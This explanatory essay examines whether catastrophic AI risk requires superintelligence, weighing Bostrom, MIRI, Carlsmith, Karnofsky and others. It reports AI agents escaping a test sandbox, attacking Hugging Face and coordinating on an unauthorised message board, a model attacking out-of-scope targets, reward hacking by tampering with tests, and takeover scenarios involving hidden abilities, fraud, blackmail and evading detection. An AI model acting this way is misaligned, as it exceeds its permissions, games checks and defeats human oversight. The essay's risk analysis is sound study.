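# Does catastrophic risk from AI require superintelligence, and how far are present methods from it?

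## The two questions and the terms they use

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause, or help people to cause, human extinction or a lasting loss of human control over the future. Researchers differ widely over how large the risk is and when it might arise. Much of their disagreement concerns superintelligence: AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No existing system fits that description, and a common argument for calm starts from this fact. In numbered form it runs:

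1. Only a superintelligence could cause human extinction or a lasting loss of human control.
2. Present methods of building AI will not produce a superintelligence soon.
3. Therefore the risk is not near.

The conclusion needs both premises. If premise 1 is false, a weaker kind of AI could cause a catastrophe, and that kind might be close even if superintelligence is far off. If premise 2 is false, superintelligence itself might be a few years away. The conclusion also assumes that nobody will soon find a better method, because premise 2 covers only present methods.

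A little probability makes the structure plainer. Take a fixed period, say ten years. Let S stand for the arrival of a superintelligence in that period and C for an AI catastrophe of either kind. Then

P(C) = P(S) × P(C | S) + P(not S) × P(C | not S).

Premise 1 sets the last factor, the chance of catastrophe without superintelligence, to zero. Premise 2 makes P(S) small, so the total probability of catastrophe is also small.

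Refuting the argument does not show that the risk is high. If, to use invented numbers, P(S) is 5 per cent and a superintelligence would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk under premise 1 is 1 per cent. If premise 1 is false and weaker AI has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total rises only to about 1.2 per cent. If weaker AI has a 5 per cent chance, the total is nearly 6 per cent. The refutation leaves these probabilities open, and they depend on what AI systems pursue, who uses them and how good the safeguards are.

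A distant risk can still call for early work. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warned that managing a potential loss of control could take substantial preparation.

### What counts as a superintelligence

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition is based on performance, so a machine could meet it without being conscious.

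Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. He estimated that at ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, far exceeds that of any existing thinking system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than chimpanzees, which could not learn algebra no matter how long they tried. Bostrom thought that any one of these could eventually build the other two.

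A second definition comes from the *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), a petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The accompanying text said that leading AI companies aim to build systems in the coming decade that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The coming decade is one reasonable reading of "soon" in premise 2. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, required only "most cognitive tasks". A system could outperform everyone at most tasks and still be poor at, for example, carrying out a plan over several months.

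AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played Go better than almost any human but could do nothing else, so it is clearly too narrow to meet any of these definitions.

A large company is harder to classify. An aircraft maker can design and build an airliner, which no individual could do. But Bostrom defined collective superintelligence by comparison with every existing thinking system, including companies, so no present company can qualify. The petition's wording covers only AI. Even without that restriction, a company is far stronger than a person only at work that many people can share. It has little advantage at other work, such as proving a difficult theorem, where it will do about as well as the best mathematician it can hire.

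A million copies of an AI system with the skills of an ordinary engineer, each running much faster than a person, might qualify as superintelligent on Bostrom's account through their speed or joint output, even though no copy is cleverer than the engineer. They might not qualify under the petition's wording, because many ordinary minds together do not always match an exceptional one. In 1999, for example, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. But voting is a crude way to pool effort, and copies of one program could probably coordinate better than strangers.

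If the million copies count as a superintelligence, premise 1 becomes easier to believe but premise 2 becomes harder, because developers would then need only an AI of ordinary ability and a great many computers. If the copies don't count, premise 1 becomes the harder one to believe. The argument works only if both premises use "superintelligence" in the same sense. The narrow sense, which excludes the copies, keeps the two questions separate and classes the copies as human-level AI in large numbers. Human-level AI can do roughly what a skilled person working remotely at a computer can do, across most fields. It is close to what many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes as matching or exceeding human-level ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

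### The word in government use

In 2026 American politicians gave the word two further meanings, neither of which suits the argument. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* summarises that meaning as any machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also gave the president's science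 adviser 60 days to propose a new definition, a deadline that Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) places in late November. Only Congress can write the new definition into statute.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their definition, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers any AI system that either outperforms people at most kinds of mental work or is capable enough to wipe out humanity or strip it of power, for instance by toppling the US government. An earlier summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set the performance threshold lower, at matching human performance across a broad range of tasks.

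A wide definition is clearly useful for a ban. In the argument for calm, though, the second alternative would make premise 1 true by definition, because any system able to disempower humanity would count as a superintelligence, however limited it was otherwise. Premise 2 would then mean that present methods will not soon produce anything able to disempower humanity, which is very nearly the conclusion.

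### Four outcomes

The word "catastrophe" also covers several outcomes, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and insist that each needs its own causal account.

Extinction is the death of every human being. An example would be a disease, designed with AI assistance, that killed everyone, including the most isolated populations. A war that killed billions and destroyed every government would not count as extinction.

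A takeover occurs when AI systems gain power over human institutions and those institutions cannot take it back. If the systems running a great power's weapons and communications stopped obeying its government, and no one could remove them, that would be a takeover, whether or not anybody died. The usual argument for premise 1 concerns takeover. According to that argument, only a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in technology and resources large enough to dominate the world.

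Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of influence over its own future. It can follow a takeover or happen without one. For example, governments and firms might hand budgets, courts and production to AI systems over several decades, until no electorate or official could reverse the arrangement. People might live comfortably throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki add that people who delegate decisions are not disempowered as long as they keep a realistic way to take those decisions back.

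Partial loss of control is the one outcome with real examples. In late July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed intrusions by their own models. The systems acted outside their limits and against other people's computers, but the developers learned what had happened, and no human institution lost power for good.

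One of these outcomes can happen without the others. A small group of people could use an obedient AI system to make the disease in the first example, and extinction would follow without any AI system gaining power. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption alone, without AI gaining it. Premise 1 might therefore be true of one outcome and false of another, so each outcome needs a separate test.

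### Degrees of loss of control

The best-known definition of loss of control comes from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which describes scenarios where general-purpose AI systems end up running beyond the control of any person or organisation, and people have "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), regaining control is instead "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording also covers disasters from which people eventually recover, so the older one is a better fit for premise 1, which concerns lasting loss. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines the term more broadly than either edition, as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model,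 and does not require the loss to be permanent.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, tried to bring order to this. Working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, they took twelve scenarios from the literature and placed each on two axes: severity, meaning how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt. They used economic impact as a stand-in for direct measurement. Three degrees resulted:

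- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as extinction would be.

The grading is useful mainly for its lower end, which distinguishes a misbehaving chatbot from a national emergency. Its boundaries are not meant to be exact, and it leaves out disempowerment, which was judged too uncertain. The scale therefore doesn't cover a permanent loss of human influence in which people remain prosperous, although premise 1 must cover that outcome.

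In their survey of definitions, some researchers tie loss of control to AI that is more intelligent than humans, and some explicitly to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks only for a "sufficiently capable machine". So people who take the danger seriously disagree about premise 1, partly over where to set the threshold. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, the abilities that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* connects with loss of control include evading oversight and executing long-term plans. A system might have both abilities without excelling at essentially everything.

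Sienicki and Sienicki offer a reason to doubt that any fixed level of ability is the right threshold. They write the gap between AI and its overseers as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where the first term stands for what AI systems can consequentially do at time t and the second for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt them. A quite limited system could open a wide gap if people deployed it at great scale with poor supervision, and a far abler one might leave no dangerous gap if supervision improved as fast. There is no agreed scale for either quantity, as they admit, so the formula is shorthand and cannot yield a measurement.

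### What "present methods" are

Premise 2 is about a particular way of building AI, which has four main parts.

Pretraining comes first. A neural network is a very large mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, or weights. Developers feed it an enormous quantity of text, cut into small pieces, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece. A training program compares this guess with the piece that really followed and shifts the weights slightly to make that piece more probable. In symbols, it lowers the average of

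−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where x_t is the piece that came next. A confident wrong guess costs a lot, and a confident right one costs almost nothing. To predict the next line of a physics derivation well, it helps to have absorbed some physics, and so the network picks up facts, languages and programming without anybody writing them in. The penalty falls in a regular way as developers add data, computation and weights, a pattern that researchers call scaling laws.

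Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own attempts at tasks. Each attempt is scored, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human ratings, another model or an automatic check, such as whether software passes its tests. Because the model is no longer copying text, it can find strategies that no one wrote down and that the developers, who choose only the score, did not choose. For example, it can get software to pass its tests by tampering with the tests instead of making the software work. Training can produce misalignment in this way, which is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend.

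Developers can also use extra computation when the model answers, without changing its weights. The model can write out long reasoning before giving a final answer, checking steps and abandoning approaches that fail. Or it can produce many answers, and a separate procedure selects one. The same model often does much better on hard problems this way, though each answer costs more.

Finally, developers run models as agents, systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools. To repair a program, for example, the model writes a request to open a file, and ordinary software carries out the request and returns the contents. The model then proposes a change, requests a test run, processes any errors and tries again. This loop may continue for hours. With suitable access, an agent can also browse the web, send messages or start more copies of itself. The harm it can do depends on that access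 as well as on the model's ability.

The term "present methods" has no sharp boundary. A larger model of the same design clearly counts. A model whose weights kept changing as it worked, so that it learned from each job as an employee does, is a borderline case. Someone could defend premise 2 by counting every important improvement as a new method, but the conclusion would then depend on the unstated assumption that no such improvement will come soon.

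## The case that only a superintelligence could take control

The usual argument for premise 1, which concerns takeover, has four steps:

1. Human beings control nearly all of the world's weapons, money, factories, computers and legal authority, and they would resist an attempt to take them.
2. An AI system could overcome that resistance only if it were much better than people at nearly everything that matters in such a contest, including strategy, technology, hacking and persuasion.
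3. A system that was strong in some of these fields and weak in others would fail where it was weak. People would notice the failure and shut the system down.
4. Therefore only a superintelligence could take over.

Almost everyone agrees that humans hold the resources today. They disagree about whether an AI would need such broad superiority to take control, and whether humans would catch a weaker system in time.

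Human conquests give some reason to doubt that an AI would need a broad advantage over people to take control. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than 200 men, and Spain ruled most of the empire within a few decades. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, arrived just after a civil war, and had many local peoples fighting on their side, but they were not cleverer than the Incas. However, Pizarro didn't depend on the Incas to stay alive, whereas an AI system runs on computers that people own, power, repair and can switch off. In this respect it starts from a much weaker position than a foreign army.

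### Decisive strategic advantage

The idea that a takeover needs a decisive strategic advantage, or world-dominating lead, owes a lot to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He listed six "cognitive superpowers", tasks at which great skill would help an AI system to gain such a lead:

- intelligence amplification, or improving AI systems, including itself
- strategizing, which covers long-range planning and outwitting opponents
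- social manipulation
- hacking
- technology research, for example into weapons or surveillance
- economic productivity, which brings in money to spend on the rest

A full superintelligence would have all six, but Bostrom thought that a system with a strong ability to improve AI could use it to acquire the other five. In his takeover story, the system first improves itself, then prepares in secret, and acts openly only once it is strong enough not to need secrecy.

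An advantage is decisive only relative to what everyone else has, so it matters how fast AI is improving when one project moves ahead. Suppose that ability, on some scale, doubles every d months, and that the leading project is L months ahead of the next. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d).

If the leading project is six months ahead and ability doubles every year, its system is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival, an advantage few people would call decisive. If ability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. No one has a scale for measuring a doubling of general ability, and even a factor of 64 might not be decisive. But the calculation shows why Bostrom thought very rapid progress would favour a single dominant system, while slow progress would probably leave several rivals that could check each other.

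His argument, if it works, shows that a superintelligence could probably take over. It doesn't show that nothing less could.

### The MIRI position

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for more than two decades, is much more confident. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that superintelligence built with anything like present understanding would probably exterminate humanity, and MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments step in aggressively and soon. *The Problem* defines superintelligence as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* defines it as AI that surpasses humanity as a whole in all strategically relevant activities. The second definition leaves very little to prove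 about who would win a conflict, because the AI would already surpass humanity at war, science and business.

In the essay, MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. In one week they would do about 190 years' worth of thinking. MIRI argues that they would beat the rest of the world because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would beat one from the eleventh century.

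One objection is that experiments, such as drug trials, take time however fast the experimenter thinks. MIRI accepts this, but replies that very fast thinkers would do what designers of space probes do, and run many simulations so that they need few physical tests. It adds that they would favour very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments at that scale finish sooner. This reply is plausible for some technologies, but less convincing for those where simulation is poor and nobody knows beforehand which test will matter.

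MIRI also expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively, and to prepare several takeover attempts at once, only one of which has to succeed.

These arguments support a conditional claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with the wrong goals, people lose. Premise 1 is the converse, that only a superintelligence could take control. It doesn't follow, just as the fact that a fall from the fiftieth floor is fatal doesn't show that a fall from the tenth is safe. MIRI comes closest to the converse when it refers to "lower, passively safe levels of capability", at which many alignment problems do not yet appear. The essay also contrasts extinction with "limited AI mishaps", such as a flood of automated misinformation during a health emergency. These passages imply that some AI is too weak to take over, which is surely true, but not that all AI short of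 superintelligence is.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), MIRI's co-founder and its president, are more explicit. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means bringing about chosen outcomes. A review in Lawfare points out that they are not worried about any existing system. But according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's fictional takeover suggests that an AI no better than a "moderately genius human" would also defeat humanity, because it could copy itself, think faster and work without rest. In the story, an AI obtains computers by fraud and theft, builds laboratories and releases a slow-spreading disease that only it can partly treat. Desperate governments give it more computers to work on treatments, and it uses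 them to build a robotic workforce. It makes itself far more capable only near the end.

*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the book's website, says the argument requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, whether quickly or slowly. *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?* (Sable is the AI in the story) adds that having one system or many would make little difference. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?* answers that an AI could use human factories, computers and DNA laboratories until it had built its own.

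So the best-known warnings about superintelligence do not support premise 1. Their writers focus on superintelligence because they expect it to arrive and think the outcome would then be nearly certain. Anyone who rejects that forecast still has to assess weaker systems on other grounds.

The strongest criticism of the MIRI position is that roughly human-level systems might exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. *The Problem* predicts that AI will pass quickly through the human range in each field. One commenter on the essay's LessWrong edition objected that this had not happened in chess, mathematics or programming. He thought three years with roughly human-level systems would make a takeover about three times less likely, because people would have time to study the systems and use them for safety research.

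A defender of the essay compared AI to a dragon that could burn down your city once full-grown. On this analogy, experience with the small dragon helps only if the lessons carry over at the first attempt, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. The critic replied that a change of circumstances doesn't by itself make failure likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Both points seem right, but neither establishes how similar the two circumstances are in the case of AI. The exchange also matters for premise 1, though neither side stressed this, because the window helps people only if the human-level systems inside it are not dangerous themselves.

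### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two Princeton computer scientists, reach a calmer conclusion by a different argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them. They would not accept premise 1 as it stands, because they think superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of their essay, singles out this point. Narayanan and Kapoor still offer the best reason to think that intelligence alone would not be enough for a takeover.

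The argument rests on a distinction between capability, which is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, and power, which is the ability to change the world. A brilliant chemist with no laboratory, money or colleagues may have far less power than a mediocre general. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say that talk of intelligence has "clouded our ability to reason clearly" by conflating the two. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human jobs to consist of directing and supervising AI.

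They add that human ability is not fixed. A modern engineer has much the same brain as a hunter of ten thousand years ago, but can do vastly more with machines, books and institutions. The realistic opponent for a hostile AI is therefore a security agency or an army that uses AI itself, perhaps AI as good as the attacker, rather than a lone person at a keyboard.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar argument. The reviewer says that by defining intelligence as prediction plus steering, they assume that anything intelligent will act on the world. Google Maps, for example, predicts journey times but cannot clear the traffic. To steer, a system also needs feedback, memory, some means of acting, and lasting goals. This is a fair complaint about the definition, but it applies less to agents, because developers deliberately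 give them tools, memory and feedback, and they pursue a goal for at least as long as a task lasts.

The argument depends on whether people will keep power away from capable systems. MIRI doubts they will, because companies build AI to have large effects, and they have to give it access to achieve those effects. A superintelligence buried underground with no connections might be harmless, but it would also be useless. Narayanan and Kapoor can correctly answer that a bank gives its staff access to money without giving any one of them access to all of it, but banks have had centuries to work out how.

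The claim that people using AI will keep pace with AI is harder to assess. For some years after computers overtook the world chess champion, a strong player with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but eventually the human added almost nothing. Politics and war are far more complex than chess, and people's knowledge of each other may stay useful there for much longer. But if the machine does all the important work, its human partner has only as much control as the machine's reliability allows.

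Another commenter in the same LessWrong discussion said that markets, bureaucracies and social networks determine what happens in the world, rather than any single powerful agent, and that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check as firms do. Someone replied that the systems might be copies of only a few models and share the same unintended goals, which would give them more reason to cooperate than employees of rival firms have. Whether competition would keep the systems in check depends on how varied they are and on whether defenders can trust their own systems.

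If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an AI would have to do more than outperform an unaided expert to take control. The level of ability it would need rises as defenders improve, and also depends on how carefully people limit what AI can access. That level might be very high in a well-defended country and much lower in one where the same system runs the banks, the power grid and the police. In that case, no fixed level of ability separates safe AI from dangerous AI, which is a problem for any version of premise 1 that specifies one.

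### Lower thresholds

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets a lower bar. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks for three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power, such as research, engineering, persuasion, or military and political strategy.
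- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness: its model represents, fairly accurately, what would follow from gaining or losing power over people.

The word "some" matters because a system could be poor at poetry, medicine and mathematics and still qualify if it were superb at a few of the relevant abilities.

Carlsmith then gives six premises about what happens by 2070. Each probability is conditional on all the premises above it.

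| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause great harm, say over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
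| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

The probability that all six hold is the product:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05.

That is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He calls the original figure highly unstable. It is unstable because the numbers are personal judgements about loosely worded claims, and small changes compound when the six factors are multiplied. If each factor were a fifth higher, with none allowed above 100 per cent, the result would be about 13 per cent.

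Someone who accepts premise 1 can reasonably grant that uneven systems might do a trillion dollars of damage and still deny that they could disempower everyone. Carlsmith puts the probability of going from the first to the second at 40 per cent. Somebody who put it at 4 per cent and kept his other numbers would get a total of about half a per cent. Much of the dispute over premise 1 is about this number, and there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

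Carlsmith counts the power that AI systems gain in aggregate, so no single system has to dominate the world or have a decisive strategic advantage. Two dozen systems in different companies and ministries might each gain a little power that people could not take back. He also puts less weight than earlier writers on very rapid progress. In a footnote, however, he allows that his general picture, in which agents much more intelligent than humans come to control the world, may require fuller automation of human abilities than his first property does. This is a concession to the other side, because human dominance on Earth may owe as much to culture and cooperation as to individual abilities.

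In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) define "prepotent" AI without comparing it to human skill. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and no group of people then alive could stop or reverse the change, even if they all agreed to try. They say outright that AI can endanger humanity's existence without being superintelligent, human-level, or general.

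They suggest three abilities that might each be enough: developing technology without human help, self-replicating very quickly, and influencing people and institutions skilfully. The second may involve little intelligence. The 1918 influenza virus had none, and no government could stop it. The virus did not end civilisation, and a self-copying technology would need raw materials, energy and a way to survive countermeasures, but the example shows that a process can be hard to stop without being intelligent.

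"Prepotent" is hard to use as a threshold because its definition refers to effects, and we can't tell by inspecting a model in a laboratory whether people could stop it once it was deployed. The Sanders and Casar bill has the same problem in its clause about systems able to disempower humanity. But Critch and Krueger do not use the term to forecast anything, and they said in 2020 that the AI of the time was too limited to be an existential danger. They claim that AI could conceivably be prepotent without general intelligence. Premise 1 holds only if that is impossible, or so unlikely that it can be ignored.

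### A system that is strong at hacking and persuasion

These thresholds differ most clearly when applied to uneven systems, such as an AI that is better than any human at breaking into computers and changing people's minds, but no better than an average adult at anything else.

| Threshold | Does this system meet it? |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence, in the narrow sense | No |
| Bostrom's cognitive superpowers | Two of the six |
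| Carlsmith's three properties | Only if it can also plan and knows what power would gain it |
| Critch and Krueger's prepotence | Only if people could no longer stop its effects |

Such a system could break into other computers, copy itself onto them, steal money and read private messages, which would give it material for blackmail. It couldn't design a new weapon or keep a power station running, but it might make up for these weaknesses by persuading people who have the skills it lacks to help, and it could use the stolen money to pay them. A recruited engineer or colonel may believe that he is serving his own country or simply earning money.

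AI Frontiers repeats an example from Yudkowsky and Soares of people giving money to an AI. Truth Terminal, an AI account on the social network X, asked for funds to rent a server and came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. A person ran the account. Its donors were amused or hoped to make a profit, and nobody was trying to stop them.

Results from 2026 suggest that present systems are moving towards this profile. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, that level meant roughly that a model could, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. This is very close to the hacking half of the example. However, the rating is OpenAI's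 judgement of its own model, and the publicly released version refuses advanced requests of this kind. To take control, a system that could hack into any target would also have to decide what to seize and then keep it.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, through software that those targets relied on, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is evidence that a model can carry out a complex attack and go beyond its instructions while doing so, which is more worrying than skill alone, but not that the model was seeking lasting power or could have kept control of the computers against people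 trying to recover them.

*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a preprint from the same institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation result is slight evidence against that prediction because donors give up money, though many are glad to have given. An officer who joins a coup risks prison or death, has colleagues who may report him, and has to stay convinced for months. Nobody has measured whether AI can persuade people to do that.

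The uneven system could therefore do harm before it becomes superintelligent, but its two skills don't amount to a plan for taking over. It most obviously lacks strategy, which includes deciding whom to recruit, in what order, and what to do when a recruit reveals the plan. A system with only average judgement would probably make mistakes, and the claim that weaker systems get caught depends on those mistakes.

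A simple model shows how much depends on detection. Suppose that a system makes repeated attempts at some decisive step. Each attempt succeeds with probability s, gets the system caught and permanently stopped with probability c, and otherwise changes nothing. The chance that it succeeds before anyone stops it is

s / (s + c).

If s is 1 per cent and c is 30 per cent, the chance that the system eventually succeeds is about 3 per cent, however many times it is willing to try. If poor monitoring lowers c to 1 per cent, the chance rises to 50 per cent, although the system is no more capable than before. MIRI is right that only one takeover attempt has to work, but catching one attempt is also enough to stop a takeover if it prevents any further attempts.

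A system short of superintelligence might still take control. If it had copied itself to computers in several countries, it could survive the loss of any one copy. If twenty separate systems each had an independent 3 per cent chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeded would be close to a half. The chances would not be independent, however, because the first discovery of an attempt would put everyone on alert. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* takes the argument much further and describes a population of "merely human-level" systems large enough to rival humanity's own.

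## Takeover by large numbers of human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, published *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* on his blog, Cold Takes, in 2022. He puts aside why AI systems might attack people and asks only who would win. He thinks human-level systems could win, even without any of Bostrom's superpowers, because there could be so many of them. He compares them to a huge, fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

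### Counting the copies

A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as the available computers allow. When training ends, the computers that did the work are free for this. Let C be the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) that training took, and r the number per second that one copy needs while it works. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the number of copies that the same amount of computation could run for a year is

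N = C / (r × 31,500,000).

Karnofsky based his inputs on a report by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation human-level AI would need, partly by comparison with the human brain. He assumed 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second to run each copy. The computation used for training would therefore be enough to run roughly 320 million copies for a year. By his count, this is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He calls this number a starting point, because the copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run on less computation.

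His figure for running a copy is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Using her estimate with the same training run would have given him about 32 million copies. He says adopting all her central assumptions would give a higher total, presumably because they also imply a larger training run.

Karnofsky had a date around 2036 in mind. As a rough illustration using present magnitudes, suppose training takes 5 × 10^26 operations, the model uses 2 × 10^11 operations for each token (piece of text) it writes, and each running copy writes 50 tokens a second. Each copy then needs 10^13 operations per second.

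| | Karnofsky's case | Present magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Operations to train | 10^30 | 5 × 10^26 |
| Operations per second for one copy | 10^14 | 10^13 |
| Copies running for a year | about 320 million | about 1.6 million |

The training run is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky's, but each copy needs only a tenth as much computation, so there are 200 times fewer copies. The figures used here are assumptions, and the number of copies depends on them. If each token took five times as much computation, there would be about 320,000 copies.

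Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the computers used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it by about 2027. His figure is close to the illustration and far below Karnofsky's result. The illustration would be closer still to his figure if training took three months, because the training computers could then run four times as many copies at once, or a little over six million.

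Part of the remaining gap comes from how fast each copy works. Karnofsky's running cost is for a system working at roughly the normal pace of a human brain, whereas Amodei expected each instance to work at ten to a hundred times human speed. A few million such instances might do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people. Fifty tokens a second is more than ten times as fast as a person talks, but writing speed is a poor guide to working speed, because a model may write thousands of tokens to solve a problem that a person solves at a glance. The 1.6 million copies are also worth fewer than 1.6 million professionals if the system still makes mistakes no professional would make.

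Numbers also help less when the parts of a job have to happen in order. If a share p of a job can be divided among n workers and the rest cannot, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n),

a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If 5 per cent of a research project consists of waiting for an experiment to finish, even a billion copies can't complete it more than twenty times faster.

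### Acting together

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies cooperate against people. Without this assumption, their numbers would not matter much, since 300 million workers with different aims would not act together. The assumption has some support, because copies of one model share the same weights and so probably share any unintended goal. They could communicate by ordinary means, such as opening email accounts.

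On the other side, copies receive different instructions and see different things. A copy whose job is to audit a company's accounts might report another copy that was stealing from them. It is also hard for a large group to keep a secret. If each of n plotters has an independent chance e of exposing the plot, it stays secret with probability

(1 − e)^n.

If e is one in a million and all 1.6 million copies take part, the probability is only about 20 per cent.

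However, copies of one model would probably not behave independently. Given the same evidence, most might report the plot or most might keep quiet, so the plot's chances of success would depend more on how the model behaves than on how many copies there were. The plotters could also be a small group, with the other copies doing their usual work without knowing about the plot.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence that agents can organise themselves. METR, which investigated it, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which went ahead without the others. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test they were taking would be scored. That aim was narrow and took days to pursue, so it is hard to know whether agents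 would keep cooperating on a plot that took years and put them in conflict with every government.

### AI systems on the human side

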